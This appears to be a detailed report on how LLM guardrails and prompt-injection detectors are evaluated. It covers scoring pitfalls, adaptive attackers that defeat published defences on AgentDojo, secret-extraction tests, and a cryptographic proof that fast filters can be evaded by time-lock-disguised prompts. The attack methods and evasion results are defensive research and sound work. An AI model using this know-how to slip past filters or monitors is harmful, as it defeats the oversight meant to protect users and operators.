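A guardrail that flags every prompt catches every attack, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of prompts that are harmful. Its F1 would be about 0.50 on Wavestone's test, 0.54 on Sendín's and 0.86 on Palit and Woods's. All seven tools that Palit and Woods tested scored below 0.86 on their 500 prompts, so blocking every prompt would have earned a higher F1 than any of them. Palit and Woods recognise this problem and warn against relying on a single metric.

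Precision depends in the same way on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. Lakera Guard's precision was 0.964 on the 500 prompts alone. With the same error rates but one attack per 1,000 prompts, it would be about 0.009. The precision of Cisco AI Defense, which won Sendín's test, would fall from 0.847 to about the same level.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can rise when a tool catches fewer attacks. LLM Guard caught 60% of attacks in the 500 prompts and 41% in a public set from the company deepset, but its accuracy was 67% on the 500 prompts and 76% on the public set. Its accuracy was higher on the public set because it raised far fewer false alarms there and because 60% of those prompts were harmless, compared with 24% of the 500.

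Wang and colleagues converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Two of the measures, added delay and memory use, favour small classifiers. Prompt Guard came first, while GuardReasoner, an LLM judge that reasons step by step, came eleventh of 13 as an output filter. Without delay and memory use, the same scores would put GuardReasoner first and Prompt Guard seventh, an order that a company with spare computing power might reasonably prefer.

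### Which attacks and which language

A guardrail's detection rate can vary widely between collections of attacks. In Wang and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online but none of the 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. In Palit and Woods' test, which included attacks produced by three automated tools, LLM Guard missed 1.7% of the attacks from one tool and 88% of those from another. An average over several sources therefore depends largely on how many prompts the researchers took from each.

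A guardrail's results also depend on the text that accompanies the prompt. When Palit and Woods put each application's own instructions before the prompt, as a developer might, LLM Guard's false positive rate rose from 12.3% to 36.3%. Lakera Guard also flagged more harmless prompts, but it caught many more attacks.

Language may explain part of Bedrock's poor result in Dutch. Sendín gives the example of the Dutch word *hoe*, which means "how" but can trigger an English moderation filter. However, Sendín didn't run the same prompts in English, and Wavestone's test differed in other ways, so the two studies can't show how much of the drop is due to language.

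### Settings and thresholds

A comparison usually tests each guardrail at only one setting, and the choice of setting can change the guardrail's rank. For example, Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as a detection. Under that rule, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 94.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate of 24 systems. If they had counted "controversial" as safe, the model would have caught 82.3% and ranked about sixteenth.

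The choice of threshold also affects the results. At its default threshold of 0.5, version 2 of Protect AI's injection classifier caught 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test and flagged 21.6% of the difficult harmless prompts. At 0.002, the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate data, it caught 91.3% and flagged 32.2%. Shire and Kim also trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A published threshold may therefore not work for a retrained version of the same product.

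Adjusting a detector's threshold doesn't always reduce false alarms enough. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1, in small steps, for each of the three detectors they trained. No detector had a threshold at which it reached an F1 of at least 0.95 and flagged no more than 10% of the difficult harmless prompts from public collections. One detector gave about a third of these prompts scores of 0.9 or more, so a modest change in the threshold would not have let them through.

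When Wavestone raised the sensitivity of the Amazon and Google filters, they missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. Its use of default settings is probably a bigger problem for tools that developers are supposed to configure. Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt in the test and LLM Guard flagged none, so most likely none of the three had been set up for the task. Wavestone recommends NeMo Guardrails for projects that need advanced customisation, which a default installation doesn't test.

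An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Waibl and colleagues tested a very short prompt and two longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct verdict 74.5% of the time with the short prompt and 84.5% with either longer one. GPT-5.2 did best with the short prompt, at 93.9%, and fell to 86.1% with one of the longer ones. The researchers used the short prompt for every general model in their main test, and they acknowledge that it understates how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 can perform.

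### What counts as harmful

Lakera Guard's false positive rate of 81.9% on jailbreaks mostly reflects how Waibl and colleagues define a false positive. They label a jailbreak prompt harmless if the request inside it is harmless. For example, a user might ask for a pancake recipe but surround the request with a long script telling the assistant that it has no rules. A product that detects attempts at manipulation would flag this prompt, and many operators would want it to.

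The other dedicated jailbreak detectors had the same difficulty. The median false positive rate on these disguised harmless prompts was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general language models. The general models also had a higher median detection rate for jailbreaks on three of the four test sets. Dedicated detectors did better on prompt injections. PIGuard, a small open classifier, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were told to judge whether a prompt was harmful, and many injections, like the earlier line about rhyme, are not. Waibl and colleagues note that telling the models to look for injections might have narrowed the gap.

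The definition of a successful attack can also differ between rows of the same table. Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026, tested three chat models and a standalone content filter with reworded harmful requests. Results varied widely by model and wording, and the content filter did worst. However, Unit 42 held the filter to a stricter standard, counting a failure whenever the filter labelled a request harmless, but counting one for a chat model only when its answer contained harmful information. Unit 42 also didn't test any harmless prompts, so the filter's false positive rate is unknown.

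### Familiar test data

A guardrail has an unfair advantage on prompts it was trained on. Palit and Woods suggest this as one reason tools had higher accuracy on deepset's public injections, along with the simplicity of the attacks. Their figures support the idea for only some tools. Lakera Guard caught 71% of the public attacks and 50% of the attacks Palit and Woods had assembled, but LLM Guard and Vigil caught a smaller share of the public ones. Waibl and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used the deepset collection, so guardrails trained on it could have had an advantage in their tests too.

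Newly written prompts can favour a model related to the one that generated them. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful requests with a version of a Mistral model. In their first run, a small Mistral model used as a judge caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. They suspected that the judge recognised the related model's style. After they had another model paraphrase the generated requests, the judge's rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

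Testing on a whole dataset that was left out of training is fairer, as Fomin's results showed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on injection detectors, describes an evaluation that does this, removes duplicates across datasets, and sets a single threshold in advance at a low false positive rate. Buyers usually can't repeat this evaluation with a commercial product, because they don't know what it was trained on.

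Shire and Kim added difficult harmless examples to the training data, written in the same style as part of their test. False alarms almost disappeared on that part, but many remained on harmless prompts from public conversations. A vendor that reports fixing its false alarms might have tested only on prompts like its training examples.

### Who ran the test

Unit 42's parent company sells products that compete with the guardrails of the three platforms Unit 42 tested. Unit 42 did not name the platforms, which protects them from unfair publicity but prevents others from repeating the test or checking whether Platform 3 still blocks mathematics questions. Sendín's biography mentions collaborations with Cisco, whose product ranked first. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI publishes an index of guardrails with its own products at the top of most categories.

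A result can be correct even when the tester has a commercial interest. Sendín gives both error rates, and Unit 42 reports that its rivals' filters worked well in several respects. But whoever runs a comparison chooses the prompts, the settings and the score, and any of these choices can reverse a ranking without anyone falsifying a number. Independent researchers have trouble getting access to products. Palit and Woods found that many providers published little documentation and that fewer than half of the commercial ones offered a free trial.

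### What a buyer can infer

A comparison is most useful when one product catches more attacks and flags fewer harmless prompts than another. In Sendín's test, Cisco's product caught 84.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 8.9% of harmless ones, while Microsoft's caught 63.8% and flagged 10.9%. A company with similar Dutch traffic has good reason to prefer Cisco's, at least at those settings. The results don't show whether Cisco's product is better than Amazon's, which caught far fewer attacks but flagged only 6.9% of harmless prompts. Either one might be better if both were adjusted to the same false positive rate.

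Differences of one or two percentage points in detection are seldom enough to choose between products, even in a careful study. Waibl and colleagues tested 1,100 harmful requests and still couldn't reliably rank Qwen3Guard, which detected 94.9% of them, above the small Mistral model, which detected 92.9%. The choice may then depend on speed and price. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt and the Mistral model took 0.43, although Qwen3Guard's figure excludes network time. Wavestone lists Google's filter at $0.10 per million tokens and Amazon's at $0.15 per million characters. An English token averages about four characters, so Google's price is roughly a sixth of Amazon's.

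A reported false positive rate of zero is reassuring only if the test was large. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. If the true rate were 1.3% and one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

A guardrail that catches 91% of attacks would need a false positive rate of at most 0.09% for at least half of its alarms to be real. To be reasonably confident of that rate, a buyer would need to see no false alarms in about 3,300 harmless prompts. Palit and Woods used 121 harmless prompts and Unit 42 used 1,000. Sendín used about 50,000, but the lowest false positive rate in that test was 6.9%.

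To measure false positives, an operator can run a few thousand ordinary prompts from its own users through each product and read the ones it flags. This gives a much better measurement than a published table. If attacks are rare, nearly all the flagged prompts will be false alarms. The detection rate is harder to check because most operators have few real attacks to test with. They have to rely on published collections, which the vendor may have used for training, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks in those collections.

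## Results when the attacker adapts to the guardrail

The small classifier PIGuard did well on the static test sets of prompt injections (fixed lists of known attacks) in Waibl and colleagues' comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested PIGuard against an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack in response to how the particular defence behaves. A standard injection never worked on an AI agent behind PIGuard, but a program that kept revising its injections succeeded in 71% of cases.

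### Trying again and learning

Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of the attacks in a static test set, so each attack has a chance p of 1% of passing. If every attempt were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes would be:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of evading the guardrail, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.97% chance in 800. Halving the success rate per attempt to 0.5% would still leave the attacker a 39% chance with 100 attempts and a 98% chance with 800.

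Real attempts are not independent. Ten versions of one idea may all fail for the same reason, which makes retrying less useful than the formula implies. But an attacker who sees how earlier attempts failed can improve on them.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured both effects. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model plays a role such as code reviewer or expense checker and has to follow a rule. Another language model gets up to 15 rounds to make it break the rule, and a program checks each reply. The attacker remembers earlier rounds, but the defender does not. The table shows how often the attacker won in 315 contests against each defender.

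| Defender | Within 1 round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would have had perfect scores in a one-round test. The attackers' success rate was still rising in the fifteenth round, so longer contests would probably have produced higher rates. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

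In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the attacker's memory but still allowed it all 15 attempts. It won none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 with memory. In those scenarios, at least, learning from failed attempts mattered far more than the number of attempts.

They also replayed the successful attacks from 62 contests. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against the other two. This helps explain why static test sets can make a new guardrail look stronger than it is, since these sets contain attacks that worked on an earlier system rather than attacks designed for the new guardrail.

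The defenders in this benchmark were language models without separate guardrails, so the rates don't apply to filters. When the defender could remember earlier rounds, the attacker won 17 of 54 contests instead of 31. That result is still relevant to filters because a guardrail that scores each message separately has no such memory.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had run into the same problem a decade earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Nasr and colleagues recount that leading conferences published many defences, and that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Adding a separate detector didn't solve the problem, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

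Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. Training gave real protection only when it generated new attacks against the current classifier at every step, and then only against those types of attack.

Researchers concluded that a convincing test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Cryptographers have made a similar assumption since the nineteenth century. The assumption fits practice, since developers usually release a defence before attackers study it.

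Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models largely dropped the practice of testing defences against attacks adapted to them. Developers instead used lists of old jailbreaks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Testing is also harder with text than with images. Programs that need little computation break image defences more reliably than people do. Programs that attack language models are slow and need a lot of computation, and skilled people often do better, so a thorough test needs human attackers too.

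### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, retested twelve published defences and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, three retrain the protected model, four are separate detectors, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

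"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences against four kinds of attacker, using the ones thought most likely to work against each defence. The first was a program that used the model's internal calculations, the second was a language model that learned from its successes and failures, and the third was a search program that kept the most promising texts and rewrote them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but in these tests they were above 90% for most of them.

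All four detectors faced the search program on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and some of the data it reads contains an injection. The program had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so it had to get past the detector and also persuade the model. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model:

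| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

The search succeeded in every case without a detector, so the detectors prevented between 6% and 29% of successes.

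The protected model made as much difference as the detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so a static test on that model would not have shown whether any of the four products helped.

As a group, hundreds of people did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. But of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

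The share of human submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. They may have reused texts that had already worked in the undefended version, or the more skilled participants may have sent a larger share of the submissions to the defended version.

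### False alarms and stricter thresholds

Nasr and colleagues measured the harm from false alarms by how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, and did not report a false positive rate for each detector. The agent completed 74.2% of these tasks without a detector and 39.2% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a false positive rate of 28.41% for Protect AI's detector on AgentDojo. This rate is per piece of data that the agent retrieved, and a task can require several. If a task needs two pieces and the detector wrongly flags each independently at that rate, both get through only 51% of the time. That would be enough to explain a drop like the one from 74.2% to 39.2%, although the number of pieces varies from task to task.

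PIGuard's result is more surprising, because it flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test. The likely reason is that an agent reads emails, calendar entries and documents, which contain many legitimate instructions that look more like injections than a typical user's question does.

A stricter threshold would make these false alarms more common. It would also do little against the successful attacks, because many of them looked like ordinary messages, with no obvious harm and no clear attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without flagging much more harmless text. They base this on the successful attacks and do not report results at a range of thresholds. They also suspect that the resistance some detectors showed might disappear if operators tuned them to an acceptable rate of false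 alarms.

A classifier that receives only a page can't tell whether the user wants the assistant to follow an instruction on it. For example, "convert all quantities to grams" is normal in a recipe, but the assistant shouldn't act on it if the user asked only for a summary.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that existing defences have a basic flaw, because they check whether retrieved text resembles an injection and not whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker who controls the retrieved text can keep rewording it, but can't change what the user asked for. In *PIArena*, a platform for comparing defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem: defences have particular difficulty when the injected task is similar to the user's own.

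He and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including PIGuard and PromptGuard. When the defences protected a small model, Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

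### Budget, feedback and comparability

The search program had advantages that many attackers lack. It could make 800 attempts at each case, and after each one it received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. A company that hosts a guardrail can limit the number of attempts and restrict access to the scores.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They distinguish a cipher that no existing computer could break from a defence that fails after a day on rented hardware. In their view, such a defence offers no real security guarantee, even if few attackers would go to the trouble.

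The results partly answer the objection about budgets. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 21 to 46 attempts, depending on which of the four detectors it was attacking, far below the limit of 800. People also produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors without a program giving them confidence scores, so the scores weren't essential either. But the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outsider attacking a company's assistant usually can't.

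Keeping a defence's design secret seems to help only a little. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time under different instructions and compares the actions from the two runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works and in 95% with it.

A developer who claims that a defence is robust should ask whether it can be broken. An operator also needs to know how much effort that takes. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which could discourage a casual attacker, particularly if the operator blocks accounts after a few alarms. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, since they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

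The researchers point out that the success rates for the twelve defences also don't form a ranking, because the tests used different benchmarks and attackers. The four detectors are easier to compare, since all faced the same search program on the same benchmark. But the researchers excluded some cases for Protect AI's detector because it had wrongly flagged the information the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it. The difference between 90% and 94% is about three cases out of 80.

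### Strong defences and weak testers

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the tester is weak. PromptArmor is a good example of how hard it can be to tell. It prompts an ordinary language model to find injected text and delete it before the agent reads the data. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with four standard attacks, and the agent itself ran on GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Clean data wrongly flagged | Injected data missed | Attacks that succeeded |
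|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| Protect AI's detector | 28.41% | 22.03% | 18.92% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

With GPT-4.1 as the guardrail, the agent also completed more user tasks under attack (72.02%, compared with 64.27% without a defence) because it could continue working with the cleaned data.

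Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against adaptive attacks, using a program that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. They ran the program once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run. None of the attacks from the first run got through PromptArmor, and 0.34% of those from the second did.

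However, the templates developed against PromptArmor were weak attacks. They succeeded only 36.99% of the time against an agent with no defence, compared with 70.48% for the other set. The program may have had too few successes against PromptArmor to improve its templates much. Each template also had to work for many different tasks, while Nasr and colleagues' search program wrote a new text for each case. The test shows that PromptArmor resists this program, which is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a search of 800 attempts per case or a competition with prizes.

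*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later tested PromptArmor, PIGuard, PromptGuard and four other defences against an attacker that learns from experience. The defences that preserved the protected model's ordinary performance were easy to break, and the more resistant ones blocked a lot of harmless text. The protected model was the small Qwen3-4B, and its tasks were mostly answering questions or summarising documents. The result therefore doesn't show how PromptArmor would do against the same attacker on AgentDojo.

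An attack success rate of zero can mean that the tester's attack was too weak. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that two established automated attackers scored 0% against two recent OpenAI models, while a stronger one succeeded in 93.8% and 45.0% of cases within ten attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found adaptive attacks far more effective than static ones on recent Anthropic models.

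### Protecting a known secret

One simple guardrail withstood an adaptive attacker, although the test favoured it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into the hidden instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker based on the same model sent ten prompts per round and used the replies to write better ones. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

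A program scored each reply. It gave 0.30 for every secret that appeared word for word, and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak. An undefended chatbot gave away everything by round 9. The other eight configurations lasted longer:

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns and an LLM judge) | 39 |
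| Security rules in the chatbot's instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but minor leaks |

A short test would have missed most of this because no defended chatbot scored above 0.7 in the first 25 rounds. The order of the five defences that broke is less certain because a second run might have produced different numbers.

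The output filter was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues repeated the 500-round test three times with the output filter alone and three times with all the defences together, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would be 30,000.

The paper concludes that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The individual defences did, but the combination of defences without an output filter held up better. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a top score of 0.10. A single secret repeated word for word would have scored 0.30, so none of the three secrets appeared in full.

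The output filter's perfect record is also less impressive than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both looked only for exact matches. If a reply had revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for reworded leaks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

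Still, a known secret is easier to protect than a general rule against harm is to enforce. Suppose the secret is a random string of 12 lowercase letters and digits. The operator knows exactly what to look for, and the comparison gives the same result however the attacker has persuaded the model. It needs no training data or threshold. False alarms are very unlikely, because there are 36¹², or nearly five billion billion, possible strings. A filter that also blocks ordinary phrases from the instructions, as this one did, could cause more false alarms, but the study reports no false positive rate.

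No such list exists for harmful content, because the same dangerous advice can be worded in countless ways and a safety warning may use many of the same words. Filtering by meaning requires a classifier or an LLM judge, and an attacker can again look for wordings that it misjudges.

Operators can also avoid part of the problem by keeping passwords and access tokens out of prompts, since a model can't reveal a password it never received. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations to separate software that the model can call.

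## Limits on filters that are cheaper than the model they protect

Better training can fix many of the errors that adaptive attackers exploit, but it can't give a filter more time to process a prompt. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no prompt filter much faster than the model behind it can protect every possible model. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) then looked for a similar weakness in real guardrails.

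### The gap in resources

Suppose a user sends a long logic puzzle whose answer is the name of a cake, and asks for the recipe. The protected model can solve the puzzle in a few hundred steps of written reasoning, but an input filter limited to 50 milliseconds can't, so it has to classify the request without identifying the cake.

Fairoze and colleagues call this resource asymmetry, and distinguish it from a lack of ability. A classifier that has never learned what "blont" means would misjudge text containing the word even if it had an hour to process it, whereas a filter that could eventually solve the cake puzzle lacks only time. Developers can train a filter to read more kinds of text, but they deliberately keep it fast and cheap to run because every message has to pass through it.

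An operator could in principle use a filter as powerful as the model it protects. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Gluch, argues that this makes little sense. An operator that trusted the filter could let it answer users and drop the other model, while an operator that didn't trust it would need a second filter to check the first.

### A puzzle with a fixed solving time

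The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to carry out a set number of steps one after another, so extra computers don't help. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a starting number r, and publishes both n and r. The solution is:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

The solver squares r and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, then repeats both steps on each result, for t squarings in total. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

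The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut, starting by calculating (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the solution is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are hundreds of digits long and t can be very large. Nobody knows a fast way for an outsider to find the primes or skip the squarings on an ordinary computer. The theorem assumes that no such way exists, but this hasn't been proved. A quantum computer could break this version of the puzzle. Other versions may resist one, but the authors leave open whether their proof extends to them.

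### The theorem

Someone could modify any ordinary language model and create a method of writing prompts that look harmless to every fast filter but get harmful answers from the modified model.

The precise statement starts with a model M that takes about t steps per token, a program G that writes harmless prompts, and a set S of harmful prompts. G's prompts must vary enough to be hard to guess, and S must be small enough that a random string is unlikely to be in it. A number λ, roughly the length of a cryptographic key, sets how hard the puzzle is to break. There is then a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that, for every M, G and S of this kind, there exist a modified model M′ and a prompt writer G′ with three properties:

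1. For every harmful prompt m in S, M′ answers the disguised prompt G′(m) almost exactly as M would answer m.
2. On prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
3. No filter that runs in far fewer than t^ε steps can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G, except with a small advantage over guessing that shrinks as λ grows.

A filter that blocks 1% of G's harmless prompts would therefore block only about 1% of the disguised harmful ones.

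The theorem introduces the filter after M′ and G′, so a single pair of M′ and G′ defeats every fast filter, including any that a developer later designs to stop that pair. Because M′ comes after M, the theorem establishes that a vulnerable model can be built from M but leaves open whether M itself is vulnerable. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn against reading it as proof that deployed models can already be jailbroken.

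### What the filter can and cannot compute

A program that writes text makes random choices. If the next word is equally likely to be "cake" or "soup", one random bit determines which word it writes. G′ encrypts the harmful prompt with the puzzle's solution as the key, then uses the puzzle and the encrypted message in place of the random bits. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the resulting text reads like any other text from G.

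The filter's designer may know exactly how this works, and the filter can quickly calculate from the text which bits guided the choices. But the resulting string looks random, as it would for a harmless prompt. Telling the two apart takes t squarings, which the filter doesn't have time to compute. M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the message and answer it. If the decrypted message isn't in S, M′ treats the prompt as an ordinary one.

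The proof is by contradiction. If a fast filter could separate the two kinds of prompt, it could also be used to learn something about the puzzle's solution quickly, which is impossible under the theorem's assumptions.

Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the limit applies to the number of steps a filter runs in sequence, not to the total amount of work. An operator therefore can't get around it by running many checks in parallel on more graphics cards. The filter would have to run more steps in sequence, which would make each message wait longer.

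### How far the result reaches

No ordinary developer would build M′, which contains a special routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have seen artificial-looking flaws lead to real thefts. In 2016, for example, an attacker took more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical.

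The better argument in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, is that an outside body might have to filter a model it can't inspect. Such a filter would need to work for every model, including a dishonestly built one, so the theorem is directly relevant to a regulator that doesn't trust a developer. A company filtering its own model has a different problem, because that model may or may not be able to unpack disguised text.

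The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a filter could still stop 99.9% of the harmful prompts people actually send. The theorem doesn't give a failure rate for any product. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which is right only in the sense that some model could be built to defeat each such system.

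The proof doesn't give a value for ε, so it doesn't determine how much faster than the model a filter has to be before it fails. Suppose ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps. The theorem would then cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's time would have ten billion steps and fall well outside the theorem. The theorem supports the claim that a filter can't be vastly faster than the model and still be reliable for every model. This is weaker than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that the resources spent on safety must match or exceed those spent on capability. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that even a filter as powerful as the model could conceivably be fooled.

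Two further theorems also cover filters that run longer than the model, as long as their running time is polynomial, the usual standard for a feasible computation. But these theorems require a modified model that either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses.

The accompanying experiments are less informative than the proofs. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreaks to two guardrails. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them as written, and between 66% and 88% when they were disguised in ways that a capable model can undo. ShieldGemma missed 79% as written and between 78% and 92% when disguised. None of the prompts contained a time-lock puzzle, and ShieldGemma's misses on undisguised jailbreaks have little to do with hidden meaning.

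In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters more and more queries to work with. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tested, but they identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the remaining ones may have been harmless.

### The theorem on output filters

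Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail too, even if it runs longer than the model. For every harmless model M, they construct a modified model M′ and a measure of harm. The answers of M′ are harmful by that measure, but no polynomial-time filter can distinguish them from M's answers.

The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. In the proof, M′ hides a puzzle in its answer, and computing the measure involves solving it, which may take exponentially longer than writing the answer did. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the measure has to be separate because, if the filter could compute it, the measure would itself be a filter.

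The result therefore applies to harm that is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. Advice to steal a tiger from a zoo is obviously harmful, and the theorem does not rule out a filter that catches it.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Harmful prompts can get past these filters too, but only if the filters are limited to edits that would leave a hidden watermark detectable.

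### Fourteen guard models

Fairoze and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) replaced the cryptography with simpler disguises that existing models can undo, given enough steps. They report that prompts disguised this way drew harmful answers from four major chat services, while three others resisted.

To study filters in isolation, the researchers tested 11 open guard models, running three of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 14 configurations. They used a benchmark of 3,930 prompts, half jailbreaks and half harmless, to calculate an AUROC and set a threshold for each guard. They then combined 100 harmful requests with 40 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts, and repeated the test with three kinds of disguise.

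The table shows nine of the 14. The scores are averages from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), not detection rates.

| Guard | Benchmark AUROC | Threshold | Plain harmful requests | Known jailbreaks | Three kinds of disguise | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.831 | 0.9999 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.91 | 52 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.853 | 0.9982 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.12 | 277 ms |
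| Protect AI | 0.921 | 0.0036 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 5 ms |
| PIGuard | 0.925 | 0.4966 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.11, 0.96, 0.26 | 6 ms |
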